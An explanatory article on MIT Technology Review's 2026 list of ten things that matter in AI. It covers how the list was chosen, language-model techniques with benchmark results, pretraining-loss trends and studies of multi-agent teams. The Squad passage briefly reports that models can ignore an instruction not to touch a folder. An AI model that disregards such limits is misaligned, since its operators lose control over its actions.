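# MIT Technology Review's "10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now" (2026): the ten entries and what became of them

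## What is the list, who chose it and what is on it?

"10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now" is an annual list of developments in artificial intelligence. MIT Technology Review, a magazine founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899, first published it on 21 April 2026. Some of its ten entries are technical, such as better versions of the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Others concern fraud, warfare and public protest. The magazine's AI reporters and editors picked the entries, and a short article explains each one.

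### From breakthrough technologies to things that matter

The list grew out of 10 Breakthrough Technologies, which the magazine has chosen from all fields every year since 2001. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2018* (2018) defines a breakthrough as a technology, or a collection of technologies, "that will have a profound effect on our lives", whether or not many people use it yet. MIT Technology Review (2026), in its January/February issue, describes technologies "poised to fundamentally alter the world". The selection method is fairly informal. David Rotman, an editor at the magazine, explained in Digital Trends' *MIT Technology Review predicts the 10 breakthrough technologies of 2020* (2020) that the team asks each writer and editor for the most important advances of the past year. MIT Technology Review Korea adds that the team then spends months vetting the candidates,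 judging each technology by its reach and its effect on society.

AI has had places on the Breakthrough list for years. The 2018 edition included "Dueling Neural Networks" and "AI for Everybody". By 2026 AI took up four of the ten places, according to the contents page of MIT Technology Review Japan's *世界を変える10大技術［2026年版］* (2026) (the title means "ten technologies that will change the world"):

- generative coding, which is the writing of software by AI;
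- AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners;
- mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer;
- hyperscale data centers, the very large computing sites on which AI runs.

The other six places went to sodium-ion batteries, next-generation nuclear power, gene therapy for a baby, the revival of lost genes, commercial space stations and embryo scoring. A list covering so many fields had little room for more than four AI entries. Amy Nordrum, the magazine's executive editor for operations, gave a similar reason for the separate list in an interview with the trade publication TechTarget (*Q&A*, 2026), saying that so much was happening in AI that the editors knew it would help to repeat the exercise for AI alone. None of the four AI picks from January became its own entry in April, although data centers reappear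 as one of the things people protest against.

According to the press release that MIT Technology Review (2026) issued on 22 April, the newsroom gathered ideas, argued over them and chose ten. Nordrum told TechTarget that the AI team, people "deep in this coverage, day in and day out", started by brainstorming about the big trends, the latest advances and the most important ways in which the technology was changing, and that some proposals merged along the way. Neither account mentions outside experts or a scoring scheme, so the list is best read as the considered opinion of one well-informed newsroom. Niall Firth, the executive editor who runs that newsroom, presents it in much the same way in the press release, as a look into the "minds and notebooks" of the reporting team and at what they are excited and worried about.

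The bigger difference from the parent list is that an entry need not be a technology. Nordrum's *10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now* (2026) offers an overview of "technologies, emerging trends, bold ideas, and powerful movements". According to the introduction excerpted in The AI Brief's *10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now* (2026), the things that matter are those "driving progress or shifting power dynamics today" that will also shape what becomes possible later. Better language models qualify as progress, while a protest movement, a national business strategy and a change in how generals take advice qualify because they move power from one group to another. By a rough count, half of the ten entries could have appeared on a list of technologies, and the other half are about what people do with AI or against it.

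The test also rules out very little, because almost anything that makes news in AI either advances the technology or changes who has power over whom. The newsroom therefore chose these ten over others by arguing about them.

### The launch and the package

Nordrum and Firth unveiled the list at EmTech AI, the magazine's AI conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. MIT Technology Review's *Exclusive First Look* (2026), the session's program page, schedules it for 4:35 to 4:55 p.m., or two minutes an entry. Everyone could read the list online. Subscribers also got the ten explanatory articles, a recording of the session and two "bonus stories about broader AI trends".

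One of the two is an essay by Mat Honan on what the magazine calls AI malaise, a widespread weariness with AI that stops short of protest. The other is about AI agents and privacy. Both appear in the July 2026 issue of the Japanese edition, whose main feature is the list. Translated back into English, their titles are roughly "In the age of AI malaise, we still understand nothing" and "Privacy on the brink: AI agents are bringing down the last bastion".

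The Japanese and Korean editions replace "things" with other terms, though neither uses "technologies". MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIの10大潮流［2026年版］* (2026) calls the entries the ten great currents in AI, and the Korean edition calls them ten keywords to watch. The Japanese editors made one substantive change, renaming the eighth entry from "China's open source bet" to "open LLMs", which removes the reference to China and the suggestion of a national gamble.

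### The ten entries

The entries below follow the magazine's order. The Japanese edition numbers them from 01 to 10, but the editors' account does not present the order as a ranking. The claims condense the press release, TechTarget's summary of the launch session and, for the first two entries, the articles themselves.

| No. | Entry | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanoid data | Companies are recording human movement on a large scale to train humanoid robots, with no guarantee that it will work. |
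| 2 | LLMs+ | The successor to today's language models will be better language models, cheaper to run and able to handle problems that take people days or weeks. |
| 3 | Supercharged scams | AI makes crime easier, from phishing emails to the search for security holes in software. |
| 4 | World models | Systems that understand the external world may escape some limits of LLMs and help AI enter physical environments. |
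| 5 | The new war room | Generative AI now advises military commanders, who take the advice seriously, even on lethal decisions. |
| 6 | Weaponized deepfakes | Faked images, video and audio of people are growing more realistic and more dangerous, and the damage to society may be permanent. |
| 7 | Agent orchestration | Teams of cooperating AI agents will reach far more complex goals than single agents could. |
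| 8 | China's open source bet | DeepSeek's success set off a wave of Chinese models that anyone may download, a strategy unlike Silicon Valley's. |
| 9 | Artificial scientists | AI agents may come to propose hypotheses, carry out experiments and work as scientists themselves. |
| 10 | Resistance | Fear for jobs, anger over data centers and ethical worries are turning into organized opposition. |

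James O'Donnell, who covers AI and hardware for the magazine, wrote the first entry. Will Douglas Heaven, its senior editor for AI, wrote the second. The eighth draws on reporting by Caiwei Chen, who covers China.

TechTarget's one-line summary of the first entry, as a bet on training robots with "LLM-inspired data", can mislead. In O'Donnell's article, the data are recordings of people doing chores and other physical work. The robot companies took from language models the hope that a machine improves if it sees enough examples.

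### Terms the entries rely on

A **language model** is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in **tokens**, which are words or parts of words. A common word like "house" is usually one token, while a rarer one may break into two or three. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A small routine picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build the answer. Computing time and price also depend on the number of tokens, so a long task costs more than a short one.

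The probabilities come out of a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. **Training** is the process that sets them. A computer shows the network a stretch of real text, checks how much probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and nudges every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over the text:

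loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.20, that token adds about 1.61 to the sum. A nudge that raises the probability to 0.25 reduces this to about 1.39. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers, so the main limit is how much text developers can get. O'Donnell writes that AI companies used all the text they could collect or, as some allege, steal. A second, much smaller round of training on example conversations and ratings of the model's answers then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

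An **agent** is an AI system that takes actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. Its software gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. An agent asked to repair a program might run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again, perhaps hundreds of times.

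Long tasks are hard for agents partly because mistakes compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't undo mistakes, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task. Agents do better than this when they check their work and correct their errors.

The last basic term is **open weights**. A trained model is in effect a file of numbers. A company can keep the file on its own servers and charge people to send text to the model, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Or it can publish the file, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model and train it further, and the company cannot then take it back. The magazine's title uses "open source", as many people do, but strictly that term would also require releasing the code and enough about the training data for others to rebuild the model. "Open-weight" is more exact for a model whose weights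 alone are public.

### What the editors said about their choices

TechTarget's interviewer asked why scams and deepfakes, entries 3 and 6, each get a place on the list. Nordrum's first thought was that one is "kind of a subset of the other". Firth said they differ in purpose: a deepfake targets a person, very often a woman, or serves a political end, while a scammer uses AI to get money with less effort.

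Nordrum then gave examples that suggest scams and deepfakes overlap, rather than one being a subset of the other. Some scams use deepfakes, such as a fraud involving a chief financial officer that cost a company money, or phone calls in which a relative's cloned voice says that they are in jail and need cash. Other scams, such as a well-written phishing email or a hunt for exploitable bugs, need no deepfake. And a faked image that someone makes to harass an ex-partner involves no fraud. Firth's distinction works reasonably well for these cases because it sorts them by the attacker's goal rather than the technique.

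Both editors thought AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. Nordrum called that normal for new technologies. Firth said that guardrails would be relatively easy to build for many of the things on the list, but that political will was missing. Firth explained that technology companies lobby hard, that most of those responsible are American, and that European rules on chatbots and deepfakes are "sort of meaningless in global terms".

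That is hard to reconcile with entry 8. In the same interview, Nordrum said that model families are increasingly open and Chinese-built, and that Chinese companies are exporting the approach to many other parts of the world. If so, a law that binds only American companies leaves out a growing share of the models in use. A filter in a company's own chat service also has no effect on models that people have already downloaded. Some guardrails may well be easy, perhaps including rules for ordinary consumer chatbots, but Firth's confidence does not carry over to open-weight models.

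The China entry was nonetheless one of Nordrum's favorites. Nordrum said most readers had heard of DeepSeek and its "big moment", but far fewer knew about the wave of companies that came after it. Nordrum was also drawn to the idea of malaise, which is not on the list. On this view, resistance describes the minority who speak out and demonstrate, while many more people are simply "checking out". Nordrum advised business leaders to admit that some of their staff had tried AI in good faith and that it had not worked for them.

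Firth's own pick was LLMs+, a term the magazine coined because everyone wanted to know what would come after LLMs. Three of the editors and reporters had been considering different answers. As they talked, Firth said, it increasingly seemed that each answer was "bolted on to LLMs", so the team combined them into one entry. Heaven's article opens with the same conclusion, that the next big thing after LLMs is more LLMs.

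## What comes after today's language models?

In the LLMs+ entry, Will Douglas Heaven sees two obstacles to building language models that can solve problems that would take people days or weeks: the models cost too much to run, and they tend to go wrong on long tasks. The entry lists three ways to cut the cost (mixture of experts, diffusion models and encoding text as images) and two ways to handle long tasks (bigger context windows and recursive language models). It doesn't discuss the view that language models are a dead end, which comes up in the discussion of world models.

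All five techniques existed before April 2026, so the entry is a prediction about which existing ideas will matter. By December there was some evidence of how accurate it was.

### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and holds most of the model's parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses all the parameters, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition).

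Mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward part with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token:

1. The network represents the token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The router multiplies this vector by a small matrix, which gives every expert a score.
2. The router keeps the few highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1.
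3. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights. The other experts stay idle.

With x for the token's vector, Eᵢ for expert i and gᵢ for its weight:

output = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts only

The next layer has its own router and its own experts, so even a short question passes through a great many combinations of them.

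Training, not the developers, determines how the model's experts divide the work. It adjusts the router along with everything else, and the resulting division often follows word forms or punctuation more than topics. Heaven writes that the method gives each part of the model expertise in a different type of task, which suggests a legal expert and a coding expert and isn't quite accurate. Developers intervene mainly to keep the load even, because a router that always sends work to the same few experts leaves the others untrained.

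Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 open-weight model, is labeled 120B-A12B, according to the newsletter *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. It has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion per token, so each token takes about 24 billion operations instead of 240 billion. Nvidia was then planning a larger model with the same ratio, with 500 billion parameters in total and 50 billion active.

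All 120 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may require any of the experts. At one byte each, they take up about 120 gigabytes. A company that serves thousands of users at once uses the same memory for all of them, but someone who wants to run the model on a laptop benefits much less from the technique.

### The cost of a long text

Attention has its own cost problem. To work out what a token means in context, a standard model compares it with the other tokens in the text, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* (2026), an August follow-up to the entry, puts a document of 10,000 words at about 50 million multiplications, counting each pair once. Counting both directions, which is simpler, gives n² comparisons for n tokens. For a million tokens, in one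 piece or in 100 chunks of 10,000:

- one piece: 1,000,000² = 10¹²
- 100 chunks: 100 × 10,000² = 10¹⁰

Splitting the text into chunks removes the comparisons between tokens in different chunks, which are 99% of the total. Whether that matters depends on the task. A search for one phone number still works, provided the number isn't split between two chunks. But if a contract defines "completion" on page 3 and sets a penalty for late completion on page 800, no chunk contains both clauses. The model can then connect them only if a person or program adds the definition to the later chunk.

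Cutting the comparisons a hundredfold reduces the total arithmetic by less than that, because every token still has to pass through the parameters. In a standard dense model with vectors of 8,000 numbers, attention takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic as everything else at a million tokens, but only about a tenth as much at 10,000. Splitting the text therefore reduces the total arithmetic about tenfold. The same estimate casts some doubt on the August article's remark that these comparisons are the main reason language models use so much power. The remark holds for very long inputs, but for ordinary ones most of the arithmetic in a dense model comes from passing tokens through the parameters, which is the part that mixture of experts reduces.

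Several startups in the August article want to change attention. Subquadratic, in Miami, uses sparse attention, which makes only some of the comparisons between words. Earlier versions captured meaning less well than full attention. The company says its model SubQ, which works out which words matter in each text, now rivals leading models on a handful of tasks, but some in the industry remain skeptical. Manifest AI, in San Francisco, replaces attention with a rolling summary that drops less relevant information as new text comes in. Because the summary doesn't grow with the text, computation rises only in proportion to length, but the model can't recover details that the summary has dropped.

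Hybrids look like the more cautious choice. Liquid AI builds models that are 20% transformer (the standard design, which uses attention) and 80% Liquid's own network design. The company says they match rivals four times their size. Nemotron 3 Super combines transformer layers with Mamba-2, a design that keeps a running summary of the input, and accepts up to a million tokens.

DeepSeek's method, the most experimental in Heaven's entry, shortens the text itself. A program draws a page as a picture, and a vision network compresses the picture into a small number of image tokens, which the language model reads in place of the words. An image token can hold several words because it is a list of continuous numbers, whereas a text token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary. Using a tenth as many tokens means a hundredth as many comparisons between tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) reported about 97%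 accuracy in recovering the text when it was compressed up to tenfold, but only about 60% at twentyfold. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable in the background reading for a long task, but hardly in a contract or code.

### Diffusion models for text

Nearly all language models write one token at a time, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the network, one after another. A diffusion model works on many positions at once. The technique is familiar from image generators, which start with random static and clean it up in steps until a picture appears.

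In one common version for text, developers train the network by hiding a random share of the tokens in real sentences and having it predict them. To write something new, the model starts with a passage in which every token is hidden. It predicts all the tokens in one pass, the program keeps the most probable predictions and hides the rest again, and the process repeats until no tokens are hidden. Inception, a Palo Alto startup, starts from a random string of words instead, but also improves the whole passage at once.

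If 50 passes are enough for 500 tokens, the answer arrives much sooner, mostly because the chip reads from memory less often. A chip that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters, and with a tenth of the passes it fetches them a tenth as often. The total arithmetic doesn't fall in the same way, since each pass covers all 500 positions.

Diffusion models write in a different order but still use transformers, so Heaven's entry is wrong to present diffusion as a way to "ditch transformers". Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, told MIT Technology Review in August, "You're still using a big transformer model".

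Diffusion was hard to apply to text because words don't blend. A pixel can change gradually from blue to red, but as Ermon says, nothing lies between "cat" and "dog". In 2024 Ermon and two Stanford colleagues worked out the mathematics for text, and their model matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at ten times the speed. Inception says its newest model, Mercury 2, matches some versions of GPT-4 and is again ten times as fast. Matching GPT-4 in 2026 still means being about three years behind. Google has a prototype called Diffusion Gemma. Diffusion could suit agents that take many quick and fairly easy steps, but so far it has helped little with problems that take days.

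### Why models lose track

Context windows have grown from several thousand tokens to a million within a few years. However, a model may not be able to use a text just because it fits in the window. Researchers call the decline in quality as prompts get longer "context rot".

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the paper from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) that Heaven's entry describes, measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a window of 272,000 tokens. The tests used three kinds of task, on texts from about 8,000 to a million tokens long. In the easiest, the model has to find one phrase hidden in unrelated text, so the amount to find doesn't grow with the text. In OOLONG, it answers questions that depend on almost every line, such as how many entries belong to a certain category. In OOLONG-Pairs, which the team derived from OOLONG, the questions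 are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length.

GPT-5 was good at finding the hidden phrase. On the other tasks its results worsened at much shorter lengths, and on OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 out of 100 with a text of only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. The usefulness of an advertised window of a million tokens therefore depends on the task. A model may be able to look something up in a text that long but make careful comparisons only in much shorter ones.

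Part of the trouble probably lies in the arithmetic of attention. The model gives every token a score for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so each additional token competes for a share. Suppose one token matters and its score is 10 points above all the others. Among n tokens its weight is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

which is about 69% for 10,000 tokens and about 2% for a million. Real models have many attention mechanisms side by side and can learn larger gaps than this, but a long text usually also contains near misses that score almost as high as the right passage. Agents have a further problem. Their own wrong turns stay in the window, and the model reads them again at every step.

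The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes what it has read when the context window is nearly full, then continues from the summary. This works as long as the omitted details aren't needed later.

### Recursive language models

Zhang and colleagues don't alter the underlying model. They keep the text outside it:

1. A program stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session, the kind in which a programmer types a command and sees the result.
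2. The model receives only a few facts about the prompt, such as its length and its first words.
3. The model writes code that inspects the text, for instance by searching for a keyword. The session runs the code and returns a shortened result.
4. The code can also call another copy of the model on any slice of the text, inside a loop if necessary, and store the answers in further variables.
5. When the model assigns a value to a variable called Final, the program returns that value as the answer.

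Heaven describes the fourth step, in which a model breaks its input into chunks and sends each one to a copy of itself. The third step often matters as much, because a keyword search can rule out most of the text before any copy reads it. Writing the calls as a loop also helps, because three lines of code can start a thousand calls, while an agent that has to write out each request manages only a few. The model builds its answer in a variable, so the answer can be longer than its context window.

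The main experiments used GPT-5 to direct the work and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. Besides the two OOLONG tests, the team used questions about collections of program code (CodeQA) and research questions whose answers are scattered across 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus). The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for OOLONG-Pairs, whose score falls for both missing and false items. OpenCode is an existing coding agent, which was given the text in a file.

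| Test | Tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | OpenCode | Recursive, no calls | Recursive, one level | Recursive, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

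On the first two tests, recursion contributes little. The version that can't call copies of itself does nearly as well as the full one, and OpenCode, which isn't recursive in this sense, does slightly better than one level of recursion. The gain there comes from keeping the text out of the context window. GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus only because the documents didn't fit. On the OOLONG tests, where the answer depends on almost every line, the recursive calls make a real difference, and on OOLONG-Pairs every other method scores far lower. The compaction figures may somewhat understate how well that method works, because the team saved money by using the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries.

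The average cost is reasonable. A BrowseComp-Plus question cost 99 cents with one level of recursion, while GPT-5-mini would cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 just to read all the documents. An OOLONG question cost 43 cents, three times as much as asking GPT-5 directly. But the standard deviation on OOLONG was 85 cents, because some runs continue for a long time without finding an answer.

The results depend heavily on how well the model divides up the problem. With Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, a second level of recursion cut the OOLONG score from 48 to 26. That model often makes syntax errors, and each level passes them on to the next. On a test of long chains of reasoning, recursion raised the overall score of the later GPT-5.2 from 38.7 to 50.6 but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. With hints on how to break the problems down, the overall score rose to 65.6 and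 the mathematics score to 32.0. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, long delays and runaway token counts.

Training may fix some of this. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of recursive work from unrelated tasks, its results improved by a median of 28%. By September, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) was treating recursion as something a model can learn. The model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes only the answer back up. Heaven's phrase "far more reliable" is too strong for long tasks in general, though it is fair for those that depend on every line.

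### What improved the models in 2026

By late 2026 the leading public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Their makers disclose little about how they built them, but in November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text, measured before any further training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use it as a shared measure for safety limits.

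The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) points out that the loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. The loss is an average of logarithms, so it can be converted into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean). The exact losses below come from a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

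| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

According to Pachocki, models can gain new abilities when the loss falls by only a few percentage points. He says abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once it fell below 0.8, and models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. He expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but cannot predict which ones.

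Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from the internal model's level to 0.70 in less than three months.

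The measurement has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, that the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

If the bend is real, it may have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power that was already available. Pachocki gives a similar account, reported by 自由時報, in which the gains of 2026 came mainly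 from long-running research and computing power, and automated research played only a small part. The bend also comes two months before Heaven's entry, so some of the better LLMs Heaven promised were already in training or finished.

Anthropic responded with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, considers loss useful for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Kaplan also stresses that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

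Pretraining therefore accounts for only part of the progress in language models. Heaven's entry never mentions reasoning models, which may account for the largest part, perhaps because they no longer seemed new by April 2026. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, although the loss barely moved. Most of the improvement came from reasoning models. Developers give such a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long chains of intermediate steps, and reinforce the chains that end correctly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures of progress, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others.

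Researchers disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI's help. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026, suspects instead that the acceleration came from large-scale reasoning training reaching Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI. Each company's pace doubled once, and OpenAI's did so in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the tests are analyzed, so neither explanation is secure.

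Of the techniques in the entry, mixture of experts is the most likely to have contributed, at least in models whose design is public. Models now also have long context windows, though context rot limits their use. Coding agents such as Claude Code use an approach similar to the recursive method, in that they can keep long material in files and hand parts of a job to other agents. Diffusion and text-as-images remain secondary projects, as far as outsiders can tell.

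Heaven's target was work that takes people days or weeks. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). That is fast progress, but the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than those Heaven had in mind. In the same period, AI solved famous problems in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong and thousands of failed attempts do no harm.

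Work without clear answers is harder to measure. Much of METR's evidence on Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica notes, it's unclear how far the speed-up extends to more complex work. A larger context window or cheaper tokens would let a model make more attempts at such work, but it would still need to pick out a good one.

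## What can teams of AI agents do that one agent cannot?

One way to pick out a good attempt is to have a second agent judge it. In the entry on agent orchestration, Heaven expects teams of agents to do far more than that.

The tools Heaven cites were already in use by April 2026. They include Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, which does similar work on office files such as spreadsheets. OpenAI's Codex is a close rival of Claude Code. OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, is a free AI agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It is mainly a single assistant, but *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes an add-on called Antfarm that runs teams of agents on it. Heaven expects such tools to change office work and worries about their safety. An agent can do more damage than a chatbot if it can send email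 and delete files.

Some AI products ran many copies of a model at once before the entry appeared. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed several, including Anthropic's Claude Research and Grok 4 Heavy. Many such setups relied on elaborate prompts, and Epoch AI predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead.

### How orchestration works

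Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five designs and recommends that most developers start with a lead agent and workers. With a checker added, it works like this:

1. The lead reads the task and splits it into parts that depend on each other as little as possible.
2. It starts a worker for each part and gives it a written brief. A worker is another run of a language model, often the same model, with its own empty context window.
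3. The workers run in parallel. Each returns a short report, not everything it has read.
4. A checker tests the results against stated criteria, preferably by running them, and sends failures back with a reason.
5. The lead combines the parts.

As in the recursive method, the lead's window fills with reports instead of raw material, which delays context rot. But the other agents never see anything a report omits. If a worker looking for security problems finds a flaw in the login system that also affects the program's design, the lead has to notice the connection and tell the worker responsible for the design. According to Anthropic, details often disappear after several handoffs.

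The other designs mostly change which agents communicate with each other. A writer and a checker can work as a pair, without a lead agent. Long-lived agents can take jobs from a shared queue, which suits work like moving 20 separate services to new software. Agents can also subscribe to the kinds of messages relevant to them, or they can all read from and write to one shared store. The shared store design needs a rule for when to stop, because two agents may otherwise keep answering each other's notes indefinitely.

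Osmani describes how workers in Claude Code's experimental Agent Teams share a list that marks each task as pending, in progress, completed or blocked. When one worker finishes a search function, the list unblocks the task of testing it, and another worker picks that up. Workers also message each other directly. Osmani recommends three to five workers, with one reviewer for every three or four builders.

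A worker's memory vanishes when it exits, so the team has to keep its state elsewhere. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* describes Squad, a system that keeps decisions and work histories in text files under Git, which programmers use to record and undo changes. Each new worker reads the files before it starts. Early on, several agents would edit the same file at nearly the same time. The combined edits made no sense, but Git didn't always flag a conflict because each version looked valid. Squad's developers now have each agent write to its own file and merge the files in a separate step. They also moved important rules from the prompts into code, because a model can ignore an instruction not to touch a folder, whereas a program can block the write.

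### When a team beats one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a simple argument against teams. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C and passes along. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in a row, and gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens to think with. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, a budget of 500 tokens gave the single agent 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. That is hardly a victory for the single agent, but the team gained nothing from its extra machinery.

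The argument assumes that the agent makes full use of the context C, which context rot prevents. Tran and Kiela accept this and expect teams to catch up when the context is long or noisy. The argument also assumes a fixed budget, but people usually start a team because they are willing to spend more.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that a team of agents can choose much less accurately than one agent given the same facts. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but additional facts, each known to only one agent, established that the other was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%.

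How much a team helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, team design and test at equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, a lead agent with workers raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because the workers could search company filings and news at the same time. On a planning test set in Minecraft, the same design cut the score from 56.8% to 28.2%, and workers that couldn't communicate scored 17.0%. One agent can make a stone wall in that game in three moves: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. The team assigned separate agents to the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the crafting agent was necessary.

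Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. I would treat that threshold as a rough guide, because their formula explains little more than a third of the variation in results and the two tests of programming and command-line work used only 20 tasks each.

The models in that study are now old. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, building a whole program from its documentation. In the benchmark used, ProgramBench, the agent can also run the original program but cannot see the tests that determine its score. The table shows the percentage of hidden tests passed on 30 random tasks, followed by gains in percentage points on 16 hard tasks. The "extra sentence" told a single agent to explore the original program thoroughly before writing anything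 and to check its work against that program.

| Model | One agent | With subagents | Cost of the team | Hard tasks: gain from subagents | Hard tasks: gain from the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times | +2.8 | −1.5 |

The gains on random tasks are small. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task. At equal cost, one agent did as well as the team or better. This contradicts Osmani's statement, given without measurements, that three focused agents consistently outperform one working three times as long.

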